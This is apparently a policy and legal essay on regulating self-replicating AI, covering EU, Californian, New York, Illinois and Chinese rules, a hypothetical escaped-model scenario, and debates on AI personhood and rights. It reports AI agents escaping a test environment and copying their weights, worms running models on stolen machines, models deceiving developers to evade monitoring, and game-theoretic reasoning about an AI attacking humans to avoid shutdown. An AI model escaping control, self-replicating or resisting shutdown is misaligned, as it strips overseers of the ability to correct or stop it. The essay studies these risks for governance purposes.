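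That calculation assumes that two years of waiting will produce the knowledge needed for the better law. Knowledge about AI comes from experiments and incidents, and companies hold much of it. Anthropic, for example, removed the most useful evidence from METR's published estimate of how fast its work was accelerating. Legislators who wait without asking for such evidence may learn little in that time.

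A law that only requires companies to test and report could be worth passing because it could help legislators write the better law sooner. Suppose they would need four years without the reports and two with them. On the same assumptions, bringing the better law forward is worth 7.6, even if the reports themselves never prevent any harm. But a regulator would have to read the reports, and trivial ones would teach legislators very little.

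Waiting won't settle some questions. Small incidents such as the July break-in show how agents get out of a test environment and how slowly a company may notice. But they don't show whether anyone could remove a capable, self-copying program from the internet while it was trying to survive, because the only complete test of that would be the event the law is meant to prevent.

### When the loss is enormous and the chance is tiny

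The model works tolerably when h is a few percent, but it breaks down when the loss is human extinction and the chance may be tiny. If L is a billion instead of 1,000 and h is one in a million, the less effective law, which failed at a yearly chance of 2%, is worth 80 and easily passes. If h is one in a billion, the same law is worth 0.08 and fails. Since nobody can measure chances that small, the answer depends entirely on a guess. At such small probabilities, nobody can rule out that the law itself would slightly increase the risk, either.

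Physicists faced a similar question before new particle accelerators opened near New York and Geneva. A few experts thought the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, while others considered this impossible. Parson explains that no one could calculate the risk with authority, and that comparisons with known processes put only weak limits on it. The experiments went ahead and no disaster followed. He thinks the episode can be seen as responsible risk assessment or as a gamble that humanity won.

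Arbel and colleagues would act without waiting for an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who suggested recasting the precautionary principle as an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where no one can say how likely a catastrophe is. In such cases they favour maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and they consider AI exactly the kind of technology this rule suits.

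Maximin gives odd results in the example above. If a law is certain to reduce the loss from 1,000 to 980 and costs 5, the worst outcome with the law is a loss of 985, compared with 1,000 without it. A lawmaker following maximin would therefore pass the law even if the chance of the scenario were one in a trillion. But most safety laws reduce the chance of a disaster, not its size. The disaster could still happen under such a law, for a total loss of 1,005, so a lawmaker following maximin strictly would reject it. Arbel and colleagues avoid the first problem by limiting the rule to plausible catastrophes, but deciding which catastrophes are plausible requires judging their probability.

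Their other arguments are better. They don't propose a ban, so much of the benefit of AI would survive regulation. They also point out that later generations can always choose to speed up, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. This asymmetry is real, but delay can also do irreversible harm. If AI could bring forward a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, speeding up later would not help the people who died during a year's delay.

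Advocates of early law can make their case without relying on a tiny probability of extinction. A worm that runs a language model on stolen computers has already worked in a closed network, and ordinary worms have caused billions of dollars of damage. A legislator deciding whether to prepare for an outbreak of AI worms can discuss its chance in percentages and its cost in dollars.

### Rules that wait for a capability

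A legislature can also pass a law now that takes effect only when a stated capability appears. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reviews a book by Matthijs Maas, who favours rules about capabilities over bans on techniques because most techniques have both good and bad uses. Parson wants early controls that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more and would let technically competent bodies decide part of what the rules cover.

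Under such a law for self-replication, a public institute might build a closed test network and publish the test conditions. If a model broke into machines on that network and installed working copies of itself on, say, a quarter of them, its developer would have duties beginning within three months to guard the weights more strictly, delay their publication and tell the government. Until those duties began, companies would have to pay only for the tests.

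In the model, this reduces n. Legislators have already had the argument and the regulator has already hired its staff, so the delay after the warning is three months instead of four years. At a yearly chance of 2%, the chance that the scenario arrives during the delay falls from 7.8% to 0.5%. The law also avoids part of Lomasky's objection, because companies don't bear its main costs if the technology develops in some other direction.

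The outcome then depends on how soon the tests detect the capability. If the institute notices it two years after it appeared, the total delay is two years and three months, and the chance rises to 4.4%, which removes more than half of the advantage. Such a lag is quite possible. In Palisade's experiments, the success rate rose so sharply between two models released nine months apart that an annual test could have missed the whole change. Discovery could be delayed further if models detect that they are being tested, or if people later write better software around a model.

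Even when a test is prompt and accurate, experts may disagree about what its result means. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports that experts disagree significantly about how to interpret measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. Some think that automating this research would transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. A company that had just crossed a threshold for this ability would have a strong incentive to hire experts from the second group. A threshold for self-replication would be easier to defend, because the institute could count the copies.

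Companies could also lobby to change the rule just before it applied to them. The EU postponed its high-risk rules within a week of their start date, which everybody had known for years. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication less weight in their safety policies as their models got better at it. Legislators can't bind their successors, but they can make the duties start automatically, so a company has to win a vote to stop them.

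They can deal with slow testing in a similar way. The statute could set a deadline for the institute to have an adequate test and, if the institute misses it, apply the duties to all the most capable models. Some harmless models would then be subject to unnecessary rules. But their developers know best how to test them, and would have a good reason to help the institute finish on time.

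## What laws in force already require

Some legislatures have already decided it is not too early. The European Union's AI Act mentions self-replication, and California's law on the most advanced models treats a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could begin. The California law has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for the largest models since August. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

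These laws require companies that develop AI to test their models, publish their safety rules and report certain incidents. If a copy of a model escapes, the developer may have to tell the authorities, but the laws don't explicitly require anyone to find the copy or switch it off.

### Self-replication in European law

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act lists dangers that general-purpose models might pose. Alongside weapons, hacking and disinformation, it includes the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Recitals are numbered paragraphs at the start of EU laws that explain what the legislators had in mind. Courts use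 them to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties themselves.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its guide to the act, requires the developer of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to assess and mitigate the risks that may come from developing, selling or using it. The developer must also protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

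The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to *Recital 111*, this is an initial threshold. It should change with the technology and be used alongside tests of capability. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the same class because of what it can do, taking into account its autonomy and access to tools. The three American states have given their regulators no similar power.

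The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail to Article 55, which doesn't mention loss of control. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that a developer must always assess: weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and it lists self-replication among the possible causes. Companies that sign the code promise to test for these risks and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

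Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Article 55 applies to all of them if their models meet the test. Companies that signed can rely on the code to show that they comply, while the others have to persuade the Commission in some other way.

The act may not cover every unreleased model. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* page, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows this gap by including models that a company uses internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. That might cover a model that writes a company's commercial software, but it less clearly covers a research model used only in hacking tests, like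 the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July. Yet Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, so a company and the Commission could each cite the act in a dispute over whether it applies to such a model.

AI agents fit the act badly in other ways. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that legislators can divide responsibility among well-defined human roles. None of these assumptions holds for a program that copies itself to strangers' servers. The European Commission calls its thinking on how to regulate agents "only preliminary at this stage".

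### The bill California rejected

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill than the law now in force. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and to hire outside auditors every year. They would also have had 72 hours to report an incident that made such harm more likely, including the escape of a model's weights.

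Much of the argument was over another requirement, that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. Developers of open-weight models objected that they couldn't switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener then limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. This made the rule workable, but a developer would not have had to stop a copy that had escaped.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, supported the bill. OpenAI thought Congress should write such rules, and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt universities and small companies. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

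Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

Later experiments on self-replication support him. The model that was best at copying itself in Palisade's tests has 27 billion parameters, and training it probably took about 6% of the computation that would have brought it under SB 1047.

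After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group, which recommended transparency and incident reporting in June 2025, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The newsletter calls the bill that followed, SB 53, a "weaker sequel". Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, so his objection about small models applies to it too. But a badly placed threshold does less harm in a law that mainly requires companies to publish and report. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and collecting the evidence that later regulation will need.

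### Risks to assess and incidents to report

SB 53 requires developers to assess much more than they have to report. They must assess "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the legal database AGORA, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model doing something on a short list, which includes "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

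The list also includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites this wording in arguing that AI agents will become subjects of law in practice. Their behaviour can comply with legal rules or break them, whether or not they are legal persons. But SB 53 gives the agent no duties of its own, and the agent's developer must assess the risk and pay any fine.

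A large developer therefore has to prepare for an escape that has never happened, which is anticipatory law in the strict sense. It has to report only a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
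- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An escaped copy that has hurt nobody is on this list only if the model deceived its developer. The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries and no damage close to $1 billion. Whether it met the last description on the list would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely went unnoticed, and on what behaviour the tests were meant to provoke.

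SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU act does. Large developers must manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Employees who work on such risks can warn the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the company may not punish them for it. An engineer could therefore warn the state about a model's escape even when the company had no duty to report it.

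### What New York removed and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required developers to report certain incidents that suggested a model could cause critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the example of a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and the National Law Review lists the "escape of model weights". That version also forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

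Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word. It no longer makes escaped weights or unrequested behaviour reportable in themselves, and it drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their previous level. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

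Hochul's objection is reasonable for unrequested behaviour, because agents often do things their users didn't ask for, and a company would have had to judge each time whether this pointed to a critical harm. The objection is much weaker for the escape of weights, because whether a copy is running on somebody else's computer is a yes-or-no question.

New York kept a shorter deadline than California and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to require reports of harmless escapes without a new statute. A company could object that the legislature deliberately took such escapes out of the law.

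Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed a similar act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own safety rules, so a developer could pass the audit and still have a dangerous model.

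Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as in effect a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. That standard may not last. Alston & Bird report that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. The state acts also let developers meet their reporting duties by following a federal rule instead, if the state has accepted that rule as equivalent.

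### China and the international statements

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 describes the danger more vividly than the Western statutes do, warning that AI might one day obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, and compete with people for control. It recommends that people make the final decisions and be able to intervene in an emergency. A national standards committee published the framework in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator.

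The framework is not legally binding and has no penalties. It may still have some influence, because the same committee writes national standards and Chinese companies have good reason to keep regulators satisfied. China's binding rules for generative AI date from August 2023 and are mainly about content. They require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register.

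Scientists had already proposed a firmer rule in March 2024, when Chinese and Western researchers, among them Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Because this line concerns what a system can do, a system can cross it in a laboratory without doing any harm. Some of the models in the replication experiments have arguably crossed it already. They had their researchers' approval, but withholding it would not in itself have stopped them, and they needed little assistance. This had no legal consequences, because the statement doesn't bind any government or company.

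Governments have used vaguer language in non-binding political statements. The Bletchley Declaration, from which the EU took its phrase about "issues of control", has no penalties and no body to enforce it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both statements leave open which government would act against a program that no government runs.

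### From the threshold to the fine

The European and American laws follow similar steps. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 1 trillion parameters, all used for every token, on 20 trillion tokens. The training takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations by the usual formula.

1. Threshold. The model is above the limits in both the EU and the three states. The company has to notify the AI Office within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the EU limit. As Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page points out, developers reserve computing power in advance, so they may know before training ends. In the three states, revenue above $500 million makes the company a "large frontier developer", with more duties than a small one.
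2. Framework. The company writes and publishes its own safety rules. They cover which capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, how it tests for them, what it does if it finds them, and how it protects unreleased weights.
3. Evaluation. It tests the model and, by the time of release, publishes a summary of the results and of how far outsiders took part.
4. Incident report. If something on the statutory list happens, it tells the authorities by a deadline.
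5. Penalty. If it skips a step, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework, a state attorney general can sue. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeated violations in New York and Illinois. Under *Article 101* of the EU act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This company could be fined up to about $60 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in an American state. A $1 million fine is 0.05% of its revenue, so the damage to its reputation would probably matter more.

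The framework is the weakest step under the state laws because the company writes the rules that it can later be fined for breaking. A company that writes strict rules therefore has more to violate than one that writes loose rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication less weight in their own policies, which the state laws allow if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. But they can't ignore the subject altogether, because the statutes' definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control.

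### A copy on somebody else's computers

No one has documented a leading company's model escaping with its own weights, but suppose it happens to the company above. On the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, its security staff discover a working copy of the model on a film studio's visual effects computers, which it reached through a badly protected connection. Nobody is directing the copy, and it hasn't hurt anyone so far.

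| Rules | Must the company report this copy? | Who receives a report, and by when | What the authority can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if the company has signed the code | Yes | The AI Office, within five days (6 March) | The company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| EU, if it has not signed | Only if this is a "serious incident" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | The same |
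| California | No, unless the model deceived the company | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days (16 March) | No shutdown; the attorney general can sue for a fine |
| New York | No, with the same exception | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours (4 March) | No shutdown; the office can write further reporting rules |
| Illinois | No, with the same exception | The state emergency agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours (4 March) | No shutdown; the attorney general can sue for a fine |
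| China's framework | No | Nobody | Nothing |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists what makes an incident serious under the act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model that copies itself without causing any of these does not meet the definition. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model exfiltrating its own weights. The voluntary code is therefore stricter than any of the binding statutes on the event that matters most in this dispute.

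China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, can require a company there to report a large incident within four hours. The rules apply to attacks of every kind, and a quiet AI copy that had done no damage might not count as a large incident.

Small changes to the story would change the company's duties under American law. If the model had falsified its activity logs to hide the copying, the company would probably have to report it in all three states. If the copy got into a hospital's network and put patients in imminent danger, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

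The deadlines also depend on what the company knows. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026. If the incident had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's on 4 August. The news was public by 22 July, so neither deadline would have made much difference. The harmful delay came before OpenAI noticed that its agents had got out, and so before any reporting deadline would have started. New York and Illinois make it harder for managers to delay the deadline by not reaching a conclusion, because the 72 hours begin once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

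A report would not remove the copy from the film studio's computers. Article 93 of the EU act lets the Commission ask the developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can't recall a copy from machines it doesn't control. The copy could keep running even if the developer stopped selling the model throughout Europe. In the United States, a state attorney general could seek a court order against the developer under older law, as California's has done against OpenAI, but the developer still couldn't recall the copy.

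The state agencies can pass a report to other parts of government. None of the three acts requires anyone to tell the film studio, the only party that can simply unplug the machines. The company would be free to call the studio and would have good reasons to, but it would also have reasons to ask its lawyers first, and the copy could move to other machines in the meantime.

### Where the duties stop

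A company that trains only models with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under the state acts. One that trains a model above that limit and earns less than $500 million a year must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be fined for not reporting them. A start-up in this position that concealed a fatal loss of control would break the reporting law but could not be fined under it.

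California's legislators knowingly left out smaller models. They wrote in the act's findings, which AGORA reproduces, that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". That time may have come for self-replication, since most of the models that have copied their own weights in experiments are small. The Commission could designate a smaller model, but it would first have to learn about the model and decide that it was as capable as the largest ones.

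The developer of an open-weight model above the threshold has the same duties to assess and publish as any other developer, but these duties don't pass to the people who run copies after release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original. For a model that took 10^25 operations, that is over 3 × 10^24, far more than the author of a worm is likely to use. A travel agency that runs such a model as a booking agent has no duties under the three state acts. In the EU it would have some if the agent were a high-risk system, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents are not necessarily classed as high-risk.

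The developer may also never hear about an incident, because it can't see what happens on a stranger's server. Its duty to report begins only when it has learned enough to recognise the incident. Bollinger and colleagues think replication across computer networks is hard to detect from public information, but much easier to detect with a regulator's access to private data. Cloud companies hold some of the best evidence, such as records of network traffic and unusual bills. None of the laws described here requires these companies to look for escaped models or report them.

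Reed and colleagues explain that regulators assume the party they regulate both knows the risks and can control them. In the film studio case, the developer recognises the copy but can't reach it, and the studio that can reach it doesn't know it is there. Once somebody puts the two in touch, they can deal with that copy. But if the program has moved on to machines whose owners nobody has identified, and its developer is bankrupt or was always too small for these laws to cover, no company is left to write the report or pay the fine.

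## Proposals for an AI that nobody operates

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to deal with an AI when no person or company remains responsible for it. Governments could hold the AI itself responsible, give it rights so that it has something to lose, shut unregistered copies out of the economy, or plan in advance how to remove it. The objection that it is too early applies much more strongly to some of these proposals than to others.

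### Electronic persons

A legal person is anyone or anything that can have legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, so a company can own a building, and a tenant can sue the company over faulty wiring. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots. As "electronic persons", they would have to make good any damage they caused. Somebody hurt by a robot could then sue the robot without working out whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the owner had been careless.

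More than 150 European experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter in April 2018. They argued that a robot treated in law like a human being would acquire human rights, and that one treated like a company would need people behind it to direct it. They also thought that supporters had overestimated what robots could do, though this objection has held up less well than the legal ones.

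Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had objected, more practically, in 2017 that people would use electronic persons to escape liability. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. The travel agency whose agent cost a hotel €200,000 could make the same argument. If the agent were a legal person with €10,000 of its own and had to pay in the agency's place, the most the hotel could recover would fall from 15% of its loss to 5%. A legislature could require electronic persons to carry insurance, but it could require operators to carry it instead, without creating a new kind of person.

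This objection is much weaker when the AI has no operator, because there is nobody left to shield. If Lucy, the self-funding program that Lopez imagines, were a legal person, a victim could sue her and collect from her account. But courts can already take property without treating it as a person. In United States v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts, filed in 2020, American prosecutors sought to seize funds that North Korean hackers had stolen, and the defendants were the accounts themselves. To seize Lucy's money, prosecutors would have to find it and get control of it, and making her a legal person wouldn't help them do either.

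Copying also makes it hard to assign liability. A court can punish a person or a company because it can tell which one committed the offence. If an AI makes a thousand copies of itself overnight, a judge has to decide whether all of them owe the original's debts. Holding them all liable would make copies that did nothing wrong pay, but otherwise the original could give its money to a copy and delete itself. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that the swarm-like nature of leading AI systems also counts against giving them human-like rights. They argue that such rights require consciousness, which current systems are unlikely to have, and that even a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness.

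Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. He doesn't accept the comparison with companies, because a company is a group of people whose decisions others can trace. Commerce doesn't require the change either, since American law already lets software make contracts that bind its user. He prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside to cover damage.

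He is less sure about superintelligence, which he thinks may force people to rethink what law is. He warns that by then humanity may no longer "control the pen" that decides who counts as a person. Then a statute passed today would help little, because whoever had that power could rewrite it. There is no good case for legislating on electronic personality now, although researchers could usefully work out how a court should tell one AI from its copies. The European Parliament changed its mind too, and in October 2020 it asked for new liability rules to start by stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

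### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have legislated in the opposite direction, enacting laws against AI personhood. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) counts such bills in 12 US states since 2022. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, as well as for land, bodies of water, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The early bills mainly targeted environmentalists and animal rights campaigners, and AI was almost an afterthought.

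Newer bills are more directly about AI. Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", and passed the state senate 26 to 6 and the house 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill in Oklahoma, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

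These laws are also anticipatory, since no American court treats an AI as a person. Their main effect is to stop judges from doing so later. Alexander and Caviola call them premature because some form of legal status might one day help hold AI agents to account. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost complains that none of the laws and bills he examined includes an expiry date or a scientific review. He suggests that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them.

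An expiry date would be sensible, but leaving it out seems to do little harm. Legislators can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote, whereas taking rights away from AI systems that already owned property and had business partners would be much harder. The bills that also declare AI to be without consciousness are harder to defend, because a legislature's power to decide who may own property doesn't let it settle a scientific question by vote.

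The most useful provision in this group would prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, and it has nothing to do with consciousness. It is part of a bill by Representative Adrielle Camuel, which James (2026) reports on in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. The provision directly answers the objection of Bryson and her co-authors. Legislators could pass such a rule now, though it can only help when there is a human defendant.

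The bans may also have a loophole. Alexander and Caviola point out that the bans don't address whether something that isn't a legal person can run a company, which is a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow this. A founder would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Other scholars dispute that this would work. If it did work, an AI that nobody operated could own property in Utah through a company, despite the ban.

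A simple statute could close the gap by requiring every company to have an identified human in charge. Hoel and Aguirre recommend control by natural persons, and British law already requires companies to have at least one human director. Criminals get round such rules by paying someone to lend their name, but the police can at least question that person. The measure is worth passing now because it costs honest companies almost nothing and would also help against ordinary fraud.

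### Rights as a safety measure

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, propose giving AI systems some rights in order to protect people. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, concerns AI that is about as capable as humans and pursues goals its owners don't share. Under present law, such an AI is property. Its owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the owner. An AI that foresaw this would have good reason to act first, against people generally and not only its owner.

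They describe the situation as a game between two players, the AI and humans. To "attack" means to try to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down. In each cell below, the first number is what the AI gets and the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

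If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by keeping the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects the worst. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so it gets 1,500 by obeying and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer this to leaving it alone. But the result depends on the numbers. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop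 the AI from fighting, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Nobody knows the real numbers, so Salib and Goldstein don't want to rely on this right.

They propose instead the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since a breach might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for some computing time. Without enforceable contracts, each side would be tempted to take what the other delivered and give nothing back. If the cheated side can sue, both sides have a reason to trade honestly, and each gains 3 from doing so.

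A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001. The game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With contract rights, an AI does better by trading if it expects humans to keep trading, but it still does better by attacking first if it expects an attack. So the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and a lot depends on whether each side trusts the other. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, as a sign of good faith.

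The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only if the discount is small enough. Let d be the chance in each round that the relationship ends for some other reason, such as a change of government. Trading for as long as possible is then worth 3/d on average, which is more than the 5,000 from attacking only if d is below 0.06%. At 0.1%, trading is worth 3,000, so attacking is worth more however many rounds there could be. With one trade a day, a daily chance of 0.06% comes to about 20% a year. An AI would therefore have to be fairly confident that human politics will stay stable to choose trading over attacking, though more frequent trade would make the condition easier to meet.

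Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, for example, have less violence between the two groups today. This supports the idea that trade reduces conflict, but neither group could copy itself overnight or do all of the other's work, as a self-replicating, superintelligent AI might.

### When one side is far stronger

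Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself could take what it wanted without trading for it. Rights would then make no difference, and "we are dead either way". They think rights would also do little in the case of weak systems, because people can already control them. The proposal therefore matters only for AI between these extremes, which they expect to be a wide range.

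One reason is that war destroys part of what the two sides have. In their example, it would destroy 20%, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect to end up with 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. But the terms get worse for people as the AI gets stronger. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, the AI could expect 93.1% from fighting. It would keep the peace only for more than that, leaving humanity less than 7%.

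Their other reason is comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. They imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly hire people to look after its servers, to free its chips for something more valuable. But an AI that was short of energy would see people as competitors for it, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

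Even where trade continues, people may not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Rights might also help a moderately powerful AI become unbeatable, because it could spend its earnings on chips or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to record how it used its computing power, cooperate with monitoring, and not improve itself without human oversight. It would have no right to reproduce, because copies could soon outnumber people. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or be barred from some kinds of business.

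Such penalties work only on an AI that wants to take part in the legal economy. A worm that runs on stolen computers would gain little from a right to pay for them, unless stealing became much riskier. The small models that spread in laboratory tests also showed no sign of the long-term calculation that the game assumes. So the proposal is least useful against the kind of self-replicating AI that researchers have come closest to building.

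Supporters of AI rights disagree about how far those rights should go. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers the fear that such rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI. It argues that switching off a cooperative system after filing legal paperwork may be easier in practice than switching off one that resists. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. Such ownership is hard to combine with an off-switch, and it would prevent courts from punishing an AI by taking away that computing power.

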